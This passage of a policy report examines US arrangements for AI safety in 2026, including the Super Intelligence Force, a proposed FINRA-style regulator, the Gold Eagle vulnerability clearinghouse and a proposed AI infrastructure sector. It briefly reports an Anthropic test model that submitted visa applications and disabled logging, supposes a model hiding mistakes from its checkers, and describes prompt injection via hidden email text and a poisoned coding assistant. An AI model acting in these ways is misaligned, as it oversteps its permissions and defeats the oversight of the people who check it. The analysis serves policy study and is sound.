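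Zuckerberg and Amodei, who both signed the accord, described it as a start. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI and supported the accord, presented it as evidence that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard University, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. The accord did nothing about that race, although Amodei had been calling for a slower pace.

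### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, on October 4, Trump announced the task force that is now the main meeting point between the White House and the developers. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that he assigned the group to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, and two officials Trump picked in December 2024, Andrew Ferguson to chair the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor to run the federal personnel office.

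Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no authority from Congress. Its leaders can use the powers they already have in their own agencies, but the group cannot make rules or fine a company. All four leaders are government officials, so the task force consults developers but does not include them as members. In that respect it resembles a government coordinating council without a matching industry council.

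The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027. It also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third includes the sort of problem that infrastructure operators know least about. The science council normally works under FACA, so the public may see more of how it reaches its advice than of the task force's own meetings.

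The most important part of the plan for AI safety is a system for developers to report incidents, which Michael is in charge of building. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safety rules. The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to correct problems.

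Reporting of this kind differs from what happens in a sector council or a consortium. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop in May, defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body about a qualifying incident. Information sharing, by contrast, is a continuing exchange in which developers, researchers, governments and civil society groups learn from each other. A reporting system could therefore give officials the facts about the disabled logging, which none of the earlier arrangements required anyone to disclose. That would depend on which incidents qualify. The model did not break into any system or harm anyone, so a definition written mainly with hacking in mind could leave out what it did.

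The task force also cannot fully carry out the warning to companies by itself. Unless a law requires reporting, a developer could keep quiet about an unreleased model without breaking any federal reporting rule, and officials might never find out. Companies have other reasons to cooperate, including federal contracts and the government's power over exports.

Geller observed that CISA had no visible role in the October announcement, although the June order had named its director among the officials responsible for the testing framework. CISA's absence matters less to developers than to the sector councils, because developers can deal with Clayton and Michael directly.

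The task force has begun to consult operators separately. At its first meeting it formed three subcommittees, one to coordinate with infrastructure companies, EconoTimes reported. The others deal with incident reporting and law enforcement. On November 12 the group discussed how operators could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Michael also described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents. The group adopted no rule at that meeting and offered operators no new legal protection. Its leaders could ask federal agencies to be lenient with companies that come forward, but only Congress could protect those companies from lawsuits.

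### An industry regulator on the model of FINRA

Some developers and officials want a permanent body with more power than any of these. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Under this arrangement, called self-regulation, a private organisation funded by the industry writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine brokers or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

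In July 2026 the administration was considering a plan, which Bessent had helped develop, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal reported that the plan would give Wall Street and the AI industry a larger say in safety standards. Bankers wanted protection against attacks made with AI, and developers wanted an end to what they saw as unpredictable interventions. Banks, which use AI, would therefore help set standards for the companies that build it, a role the sector councils do not have.

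Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan that week. He proposed a standards body under federal oversight, with a board of independent technical experts to review AI models. The industry would pay for the body's staff and computing power. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to design tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea.

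Industry money would help the body hire people who can test frontier models, whose salaries the government has trouble paying. It would also make the body dependent on the companies it tests. To counter this, Hassabis proposes putting independent experts on the board and having the government oversee it. How well that works would depend on who appoints the experts and whether they could work for a developer afterwards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such design choices would decide whether the body was effective.

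The comparison with FINRA is weakest on authority. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a broker who loses that membership can no longer do that business. No equivalent law covers AI developers, and the SEC, which oversees FINRA, has its expertise in securities. If the president created an AI body by executive order, a developer could probably refuse to join, or quit after a bad review. Congress would have to pass a law before the body could bar an unsafe model, and Congress has been unable to agree on AI legislation.

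Graham Steele (2026) makes a broader objection in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*. He accepts that an industry body could have a narrow role but argues, from the history of financial regulation, that it cannot replace public oversight. For example, FINRA, which oversees brokers, is only one part of a system that also includes the SEC, the courts and a large body of securities law. A copy of FINRA without the rest of that system would be much weaker.

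Sacks objected from the opposite side, blaming the progress of Chinese models partly on Americans "tying [themselves] in knots", including by pushing for government approval of AI models. Officials circulated a draft executive order to set up a self-regulatory body, but the work then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The September accord asked the companies to police themselves without such a body. But in October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton might allow industry leaders to set one up for safety and security standards. That would be a smaller step than Bessent's plan if the SEC did not supervise it.

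### The channels compared with a sector council

AI developers have had easier access to senior officials than most infrastructure companies get through a sector coordinating council. None of these boards and agreements has required developers to agree on a position with the hospitals, banks and utilities that buy their products.

| Channel | Who chooses the participants | Who else takes part | What the public can see | What it can decide |
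|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector coordinating council | The sector's companies, subject to CISA's approval | Federal, state and local agencies | Whatever the council or agency publishes or has to release on request | Nothing binding; it recommends |
| AI Safety and Security Board (2024–25) | The secretary of homeland security | Operators, civil society, researchers, elected officials | The November 2024 framework | Nothing binding; it advised the secretary |
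| AI Safety Institute Consortium (from 2024) | NIST, from applicants | Universities, civil society, other companies | Technical guidance that NIST publishes | Nothing binding; it develops methods |
| Testing under Executive Order 14409 | Developers volunteer | Security agencies, then trusted partners | The order; the benchmarking process is classified | Which models count as covered, but not whether to release them |
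| White House accord | The White House and six companies | Outside auditors | The text | Each company applies its own controls |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Developers, operators and civil society, as consulted | Announcements and press accounts | Its own plans; it cannot make rules |
| FINRA-style body (proposed) | Undecided | Independent experts, under Hassabis's plan | Undecided | Possibly standards and model reviews; binding powers would probably need a law |

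## Exchanges that share technical findings instead of advice

Telling the government what it should do about AI is different from telling it that something is broken. "Regulators should require a person to confirm dangerous commands" is advice, while "Version 4 of this pump controller accepts a blank password" is a finding. An official can reasonably disagree with the advice, but an engineer with the controller can check whether the finding is true. Evidence of an attack in progress, such as the internet address it comes from, is also a finding. The 2015 information-sharing law calls such details "cyber threat indicators". Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) explains that these indicators include information used to describe or identify security vulnerabilities.

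Advice carries more weight when many companies agree on it, so a council needs broad membership and time for debate. Sharing a technical finding requires only someone who knows about the problem, someone who can check it and someone who can fix it. For the pump controller, the most useful participant may be a volunteer who maintains a small piece of its software and has never heard of the water sector's council.

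Findings also lose value quickly. Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The security company Mandiant said in March that, on average, patches arrived seven days after the attacks. A council that took two months to agree on what to say about such a flaw would be far too late.

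The legal risks differ too. A council worries mainly about open-meetings law, which does not normally apply when one company reports a fact. The company worries that a customer will sue, a regulator will open a case, or details of a flaw will leak before it is patched.

### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan for and respond to cyberattacks together with industry. Software and security companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies take part. In January 2025 CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can use the collaborative when an attack or flaw involves AI. About 150 specialists contributed, and CISA tested the ideas in two exercises in 2024.

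The playbook encourages companies to share suspicious activity early, before they know whether it is an attack. For a confirmed incident or vulnerability, it provides a checklist covering what happened, how the company noticed, which AI systems are affected and what the company has done about it. Suppose a bank discovers that hidden text in customers' emails can make its AI assistant reveal account details. A good report would include the hidden text, the name and version of the model, and whether any filter stopped the attack.

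CISA checks the report, compares it with others and decides who else needs it. It can warn other companies and agencies, work with the supplier on a fix or publish an advisory. The bank can limit who sees the details by using the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code that runs from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). CISA could therefore warn other banks about the hidden text without identifying the bank that reported it.

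Reporting is voluntary, and the playbook is about cybersecurity. The hospital whose sepsis software began to miss patients after its record system changed would have nothing to report, because nobody attacked the software. CISA published the playbook six days before the change of administration and has since lost many of the staff and contacts such work depends on. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should restaff the agency and "rebuild the relationships" before it creates anything new.

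### The planned ISAC for AI

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DHS to establish an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, working with the Commerce Department's CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, and it would serve every infrastructure sector.

Cybersecurity Dive reported on the plan's progress before ANCHOR-CI replaced CIPAC in July 2026. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo on how to set up the center was circulating among agencies, with several options open and no timeline. He wanted to settle the design first so that the industry would not feel it had to create "a separate, parallel group". The government does not appear to have announced a launch since the report.

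AI threats may not need a center of their own. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, suggested in CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* that some existing channels could probably handle them. A fraudulent email, for example, may need the same response whether a person or an AI wrote it. Daniel also acknowledged that AI attacks might turn out to be fundamentally different. A dedicated center would help most with flaws in the models themselves. A bank's ISAC can warn its members about a trick that makes a chatbot ignore its rules, but it needs the model's developer to identify which other products share the weakness.

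### What frontier developers tell each other

The AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models.

The forum's agreement is unusual because it also covers what models can do. An ordinary security exchange covers weaknesses in a product or the people attacking it. Under this agreement, a developer can also tell its competitors that a new model has become good at something dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack, even if the model is working as designed and nobody has misused it. The other companies can then test their own models for the same skill.

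The government is not a party to the agreement and does not automatically receive what the members share, though any member can tell an agency separately, for example through the testing arrangements with CAISI. The absence of officials probably makes the companies franker with each other, but it also means that six companies could all know about a dangerous capability while the agencies responsible for power stations and hospitals did not. The 2015 law is also a poor fit for this part of the exchange, because a test result about what a model can do may not count as a cyber threat indicator.

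### Why the government created Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws, on July 14, 2026, in response to a sudden rise in the number of flaws people can find with AI. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can write a working attack as they discover a flaw, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026). Defenders can use the same models, but finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Luta Security, a vulnerability disclosure firm, says AI produces reports far faster than people can check them and repair the code.

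The pressure is worst in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Banks, hospitals and utilities rely on it, frequently without knowing, because it is built into products they buy. Its maintainers told Cybersecurity Dive that AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them, and that some were startlingly accurate.

More reports of software flaws do not necessarily mean more danger. Participants in a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), which assigns standard reference numbers to publicly known flaws, stressed that the risk depends on whether attackers can exploit a flaw and where the software is running. Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in its July release, according to The CyberWire. That figure measures how much patching customers had to do that month, but not how many of the flaws were serious or how many were found by AI.

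### From a report to a patch

The Treasury runs Gold Eagle, with CISA and the Pentagon. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which partly explains the Treasury's role. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, does much of the technical work. The center runs an online platform called VINCE, where people who find flaws can communicate with the companies that have to fix them.

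Suppose a researcher uses a frontier model to scan an open-source program and finds a flaw that would let an intruder change the settings on hospital drug pumps. In early accounts, the researcher would report it through VINCE, which officials presented as the entry point to Gold Eagle. CISA's August 14 fact sheet reversed that order, which K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) had also done. Gold Eagle takes in AI-generated reports in bulk and passes selected ones to VINCE, while flaws that people find in the traditional way still go straight to VINCE. CISA's account is the better guide because the agency helps run both Gold Eagle and VINCE.

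Gold Eagle first removes duplicate reports, which matters when hundreds of people use similar models to search the same code. It then tests whether each reported flaw is real. Reports that meet the standard for coordinated disclosure open a case in VINCE, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). Coordinated disclosure means the finder tells the supplier privately and they agree when to publish, ideally once a patch exists.

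CISA and the Carnegie Mellon center then rank flaws using a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which replaces a numerical score with a series of questions. These cover whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control it would give, and how it would affect essential services and people. The answers lead to a recommended action, from monitoring the flaw to fixing it immediately. The drug pump flaw would rank high because patients could die, even if relatively few hospitals used that model of pump.

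A senior White House official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* that engineers from industry and government would work together on triage and fixes. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* reported that Gold Eagle's role is to coordinate repairs. Companies take part voluntarily. To fix a flaw in a program used in hospital pumps, the program's maintainers have to write or accept the patch, the pump maker has to build it into an update, and each hospital has to install it, and any of them can be slow. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, took months of work to fix across the economy because few companies had recorded which products contained the tool.

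Attacks already under way should be reported through existing incident-reporting channels rather than these exchanges, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A hospital would use those channels, for example, if someone were changing its pump settings.

### Who gets in, and who is protected

The White House launched Gold Eagle without naming the participating companies, though Anthropic said it would join. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told reporters that Gold Eagle included developers of open-source AI models but did not say which ones (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

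Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement also did not explain which infrastructure companies would see the findings, how the programme would choose software to test, or how long participants would keep a flaw to themselves. It was unclear whether a software company could warn its own customers about a flaw it learned of through the programme, or whether anyone would have to commit to writing or installing patches.

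Access matters most to the smallest operators. A large bank can pay for its own scans, but a rural hospital depends on someone telling it what to fix. Sending early warnings only to selected companies leaves the hospital exposed while they patch, but sending them to every hospital makes a leak likely, and attackers can use a leaked warning as instructions. At the launch, officials were still building a system to distribute the details safely.

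The database of unfixed flaws is itself a risk. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, asked why an attacker would break into a thousand software projects when one database held all their flaws.

Companies also want to know what happens to them after they report. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting. The 2015 law should cover many reports, but K&L Gates advises companies not to assume that sending one through a university's platform counts as sharing it with the federal government. The university's institute is a federally funded research center, so it has to stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, which is a good reason to trust it with secrets but doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit.

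Researchers who find flaws have even weaker protection. The Justice Department's policy is not to prosecute good-faith security research, but any administration can change it, and it does not stop companies from suing.

The White House official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 law, which DiMolfetta reported now runs only to December 11. Shane Barney, a former head of information security at a federal agency, wants Congress to amend the law on reporting to give clearer protection to companies that come forward. He told GovCIO Media & Research, in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, that companies might otherwise hold back, particularly when a flaw has no fix yet.

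### Results so far

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws. It does not appear to have published how many reports have come in since, how many were real or how many led to patches. Moussouris had asked for such figures in August, urging the Treasury to record a starting point, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

Specialists interviewed that month doubted that the programme could handle the volume. Moussouris said that the Carnegie Mellon center had too few analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months without more money. She also thought the Treasury had neither the experience nor the relationships for the work. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maintainers first and to use the clearinghouse only when a flaw needed national coordination.

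Industry also has its own schemes. The Linux Foundation set up Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, and Chainguard created Athena. Stamos saw no need for the government to step in. He and Lorenc both work for companies that sell software security, so they have some interest in a small federal role. But Lorenc also thought the government had an important job telling people about flaws and what to do about them. It knows more than any company about which systems foreign governments are trying to attack, and could use that knowledge to decide which of several thousand patches a water utility should install first. This seems a more promising use of Gold Eagle than trying to check everything the models find.

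### A model that can attack industrial controllers

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and start motors in factories and water plants. The model takes over several brands of controller without help, and nobody outside the company knows about it.

An exchange can do much to protect operators from the specific flaws the model used. The developer can report them to Gold Eagle, the coordinators can contact the manufacturers, and CISA can warn operators once there is a patch. Some plants run custom equipment that nobody can patch, and others can install an update only during a planned shutdown. CISA can recommend other precautions to these plants, such as disconnecting the controller from outside networks.

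Some of what the model did may not involve a flaw in the usual sense. Many older controllers obey any correctly written command that reaches them, because their designers assumed that only trusted staff would be on the network. The model would only need to reach the controller and send the command. Because there is no faulty code to fix, the remedy is to replace the controller or rebuild the network around it, which can take years.

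Even perfect patches would leave the model's ability in place, and it could attack the next controller it came across. The developer could tell other members of the Frontier Model Forum, who could then test their own models. To inform the government, it could use the June order's separate process for testing frontier models, which Gold Eagle does not change. By then the main questions are no longer technical:

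| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to release the model, and with what limits | The developer, unless the government uses a power such as export controls |
| Which operators can use the model early to check their own plants | The developer and the government together, under the June order |
| Whether to stop a plant to install a patch | The operator, or a regulator with authority over it |
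| Who pays to replace controllers that cannot be made safe | Operators and their customers, unless Congress provides money |

Sharing facts better would still improve these decisions. In the June 2026 dispute that temporarily took Anthropic's best models offline, the company objected that the government was reacting to a narrow way around a model's safeguards. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls the episode a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went, without a shared set of facts. An exchange could have given both sides the same test results. The two sides might still have disagreed about how much risk to water plants and hospitals was acceptable, and an exchange has no authority to settle that.

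Hersman expects the next such dispute to be about biology, where the government and industry have no established way to share findings. Gold Eagle would have had no software flaw to receive if the model had been good at designing biological viruses instead of attacking valves.

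## Whether AI should have its own sector council

Frontier AI developers mostly deal with the White House directly, while the hospitals and utilities that buy their models advise the government through sector councils. The president could bring developers into the council system by making AI the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with a lead agency and its own council. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy non-profit, proposed this on August 20, 2026.

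### The proposal

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov count as part of the sector any organisation, facility, technology or industry "whose primary purpose is the development, training, deployment, and operation of AI systems". They name four parts:

- "Brains" are the models, the software for training and testing them, and the labs that do this work.
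- "Brawn" is the data centres that run AI and the hardware inside them.
- "Building blocks" are specialised chips, the factories that make them and their supply chain.
- "Benefit delivery" covers the platforms through which customers use the models.

A power station that supplies the general grid would stay in the energy sector, but a generator on a data centre's own campus would count as part of the AI sector.

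A lead agency would work with these companies on security standards and identify the firms whose failure would do the most damage. It could also help them build faster, through financing, quicker permits and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president steer industrial production. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they legally could. The companies would come under a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, says the benefits also include free help after an attack and threat intelligence tailored to the company.

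CyberScoop reports that the proposal would make CISA the lead agency. The paper itself calls only for an "AI-specific" agency, though it gives CISA several tasks. Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that span industries.

AI might not get some of these benefits. For example, the proposal would give AI a place in the national risk management plan, but that plan comes from NSM-22, which DHS has paused. The lead agency would still have its duties under the 2021 statute, which lets it recommend security measures but not order them. Kelly and Maksimov therefore also ask Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines.

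### Coherence

The Department of Homeland Security (2021) gave the president five questions for judging a possible new sector. Kelly and Maksimov condense them into four tests. CISA should recommend a new sector only if the answer to all five questions is yes. The answers are supposed to come from discussions with agencies and industry, so a paper alone can't settle them.

A sector is coherent only if it is a logical collection of assets that performs a common function. Kelly and Maksimov argue that the four parts of their AI sector meet this requirement because together they produce AI and deliver it to customers.

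But many of these assets also serve other purposes. A data centre might rent half its machines to an AI developer and half to an airline for its booking system. Google builds frontier models but earns most of its money from advertising. The "primary purpose" rule leaves an agency unsure which companies to call in an emergency. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which favours light regulation, considers the present policy "simply unfit for any AI regulatory task", partly because its sector boundaries are already unclear. An AI sector that overlapped with information technology, communications, energy and manufacturing would make them even less clear.

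The companies also disagree about policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic had left the trade association ITI, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The reason given was ITI's opposition to adding three bills on chips to the annual defense bill. This is weaker evidence against an AI sector than it seems, because hospitals and insurers fight over money and still share a council. An AI council could leave out export policy and work on model theft, but it would still have to decide who belongs.

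### Harm if disrupted

The second test, which follows the legal definition of critical infrastructure, is whether a disruption could have a debilitating effect. Kelly and Maksimov mainly argue that because many services depend on a few models, one compromised model could cause widespread problems. In July 2025 an attacker put malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from running.

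Their evidence of dependence is less convincing. They cite a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI several times a week or daily. But an official who loses a chatbot for a day can still write a memo, so frequent use doesn't show that an outage would be debilitating.

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, has a more basic objection. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, which came out before the proposal, he described AI as something "generated and derived from" what infrastructure provides. He said the things that make AI work, such as data centres and communications networks, are "probably critical". If so, the government could protect those and leave AI off the list.

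That works for a power cut or a bombed building, such as when Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. It doesn't work for the coding assistant, because every data centre and cable was intact when the bad instructions went out. AI is also rapidly becoming integral to the functioning of American infrastructure, according to Pendleton and colleagues. The case for answering yes to this test is fairly good and getting better.

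### A gap in governance

To qualify as a new sector, AI must also face risks that existing arrangements don't fully address. Kelly and Maksimov argue that no authority covers AI's risks at the scale the country now uses it. They list threats with few parallels elsewhere, such as corrupting a model's training data or stealing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Another is distillation, in which someone questions a model repeatedly and trains a copy on the answers. In *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, Justice says ARI thinks voluntary corporate measures should not be AI's only protection.

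But designation would mostly add another voluntary arrangement alongside federal testing and Gold Eagle. The 2022 reporting law would add a legal obligation, but it concerns cyberattacks, so a developer whose model deceived its testers might have nothing to report.

Part of the gap concerns data centres rather than AI as a whole. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that data centres have no designation, and that no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. The president could assign data centres to an agency without deciding what to do about models. The gap for models is a lack of binding authority, which Congress would have to provide.

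### Benefit from coordination

The last test is whether the industry needs a partnership beyond those it already has. Kelly and Maksimov say that a lab's own defenses cover only the company itself, and that no company can hold off a hostile state alone. Their argument is most persuasive for intelligence, because even a rich developer can't buy what the government knows about a foreign spy service's plans.

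The space industry is a good counterexample. It has no designation, but its ISAC has run a watch center in Colorado since 2023, as Visner (2026) told a House subcommittee in April, and has announced hubs in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. AI developers have the Frontier Model Forum, which could grow in the same way. Space companies might have done even better with designation, but they were able to organize without it.

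CISA may also have too little to offer a new sector. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. The president's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, though the acting director planned to hire more than 300 people. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reported that CISA was also rolling back services for infrastructure companies.

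Kolasky, the former CISA official who wrote the Carnegie paper with Pendleton, thinks the agency is well placed to lead but doubts that copying the existing model is enough. He told CyberScoop that the present 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". Designating AI as a sector wouldn't determine whether its council became as active as the finance council or rarely produced anything.

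### Space, cloud computing and the fight over who leads

Other industries have made similar claims. The 2021 DHS report recommended evaluating space and the bioeconomy, which uses biology to make products such as drugs and fuels, as possible sectors. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reported that President Biden added neither when he signed NSM-22. Senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough.

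Kelly and Maksimov reply that AI's threats are unique and that, unlike space, AI has no established regulators. This answers the objection to the bioeconomy better than the one to space. Their own case for AI rests on its deep integration into finance, energy, defense and government, and officials turned space down for nearly the same reason.

Hayden notes that designation has also been sought for cloud computing. Many companies depend on a few cloud suppliers, much as they depend on a few models. If that dependence justifies designating AI, it probably justifies designating cloud computing too, and many of the same data centres would then fall under both sectors.

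He also expects agencies to fight over which one leads. Every agency involved has to agree on the choice, and he says the attempt to create a space sector showed how hard that is. The Commerce Department has CAISI, the Treasury runs Gold Eagle, and both departments have had more influence on AI policy under President Trump than CISA has. CISA would be competing from a weak position. Geller also found it missing from the Super Intelligence Force, and its acting director doesn't think AI is infrastructure.

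### Other ways to seat developers

The quickest change would be to give AI developers seats on the information technology council. CISA's *Information Technology Sector Coordination Council* listed Amazon Web Services and Apple as members in early 2025, but not Anthropic. According to Hayden, ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so the president would not have to act. But the council's members range from the consultancy Accenture to the router maker Belkin. A developer that wanted to discuss deceptive models would have to compete for time with members whose main worry is ordinary software.

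Under ANCHOR-CI, CISA could instead create a cross-sector council on AI, with developers and infrastructure operators as members. If a model started giving bad advice to hospitals and power companies in the same week, the operators who noticed the problem could talk to the developers able to find the cause. This fits Kolasky's view that every sector will rely on AI and needs to understand how. The framework also allows councils for industries that fit no existing sector, so CISA could give AI companies their own council without designation. Kolasky thinks it is still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI will work better than the system it replaced.

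Leaving things as they are would suit CISA's current direction. Andersen wants to concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most harm, and to rely less on broad sectors. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reported in November that the agency had picked about 100 vital companies for direct talks. *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency is also looking for generalists instead of sector specialists. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has told federal agencies to hand most infrastructure risk work to the states. This makes a new federal sector less likely.

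By early December 2026 the government had not designated AI as critical infrastructure. CISA does not appear to have announced an AI council or added OpenAI or Anthropic to the information technology council. Hayden and Kolasky both expect the government to cover frontier AI as critical infrastructure eventually, and Hayden thinks it might do so through an existing sector. For now, a cross-sector council looks like the best option because it needs no new directive and would put developers in regular contact with the operators who use their models.

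### An asset to protect or a danger to control

The legal definition of critical infrastructure depends on the harm that would follow from a system's "incapacity or destruction". A water plant qualifies because people would suffer if it stopped. None of the five questions from 2021 covers the harm a sector could do while working properly. Much AI safety work starts with that possibility, such as a model helping someone design a virus.

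The 16 sectors include dangerous industries, such as chemicals and nuclear power. But reactor safety depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not the nuclear industry's council. The commission licenses the plants, inspects them and can order them to shut down. AI has no equivalent regulator, so a new council could easily become the main place where government and industry discussed AI's dangers, without any of the commission's powers.

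Kelly and Maksimov also address danger from the models. They want developers to build reliable systems as well as keep intruders out, and they want CISA and NIST to classify AI systems partly by their possible effects on health and safety. But designation would mostly protect the industry. Help with faster construction would also promote it, so someone worried about the pace of AI development might well oppose that help.

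Sometimes protecting the company also protects the public. Guarding a model's weights, for example, protects a valuable asset from competitors and also keeps criminals from using the model to do harm. Similarly, if several large data centres disconnect themselves during a grid fault, the sudden drop in demand can destabilise a whole region's power supply. Their operators could agree with utilities on a safer way to disconnect, and a council would be a sensible place to do it.

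The two aims conflict when the safest option is to switch a model off. Suppose a developer discovers that a model used by several grid operators has been hiding its mistakes from the people who check its work. An agency responsible for keeping the sector running would want to give the operators time to find a replacement, while one responsible for controlling the danger might want the model offline immediately. Critical status would help the developer argue for delay, because the government would already have called the service vital.

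Members would also have different reasons to speak up about each aim:

| Member | Protecting the industry | Danger from its products |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Would want intelligence about spies and help guarding model weights | Could be reluctant to describe faults in front of rivals |
| Data centre operators | Would want reliable power, quicker permits and protection from attack | Know little about how the models behave |
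| Chip makers | Would want secure supplies and factories | Could lose sales if the government limited computing power |
| Delivery platforms | Would want early warning of tampered models | May see misuse first, but could lose customers by reporting it |

A company that reports an outside attack gets sympathy and perhaps federal help, while one that reports a problem with its own model may face lawsuits or a delayed release. Officials would therefore probably hear much more about foreign spies than about models that deceive their testers. A developer with strict safety practices might be an exception if it wanted rules that forced its competitors to match them. Axios reported that Anthropic has already split from OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation. Even such a developer would have more reason to describe the general danger than its own latest failure.

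One council could protect AI companies and deal with the dangers that outsiders create by stealing or sabotaging models. But it would be poorly suited to deciding whether a dangerous model should stay in use. The people who decide that should be able to examine the model themselves and have no stake in keeping it running. CAISI currently comes closest to meeting these requirements, though it cannot block a release. The council would still need some of CAISI's test results, because how heavily a company should guard a model depends on what a thief could do with it.

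## The case for relying on industry's knowledge

Whether the government creates a council for AI or keeps the ones it has, the reason for consulting companies in private is much the same. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies know things about AI risk that the government does not.
2. They will share this knowledge only in a protected setting.
3. The councils represent their sectors well enough to be worth hearing.
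4. The resulting advice improves the government's decisions.

The argument needs all four. There is strong evidence that companies have useful knowledge, but little evidence that their advice leads to better decisions.

### What companies know

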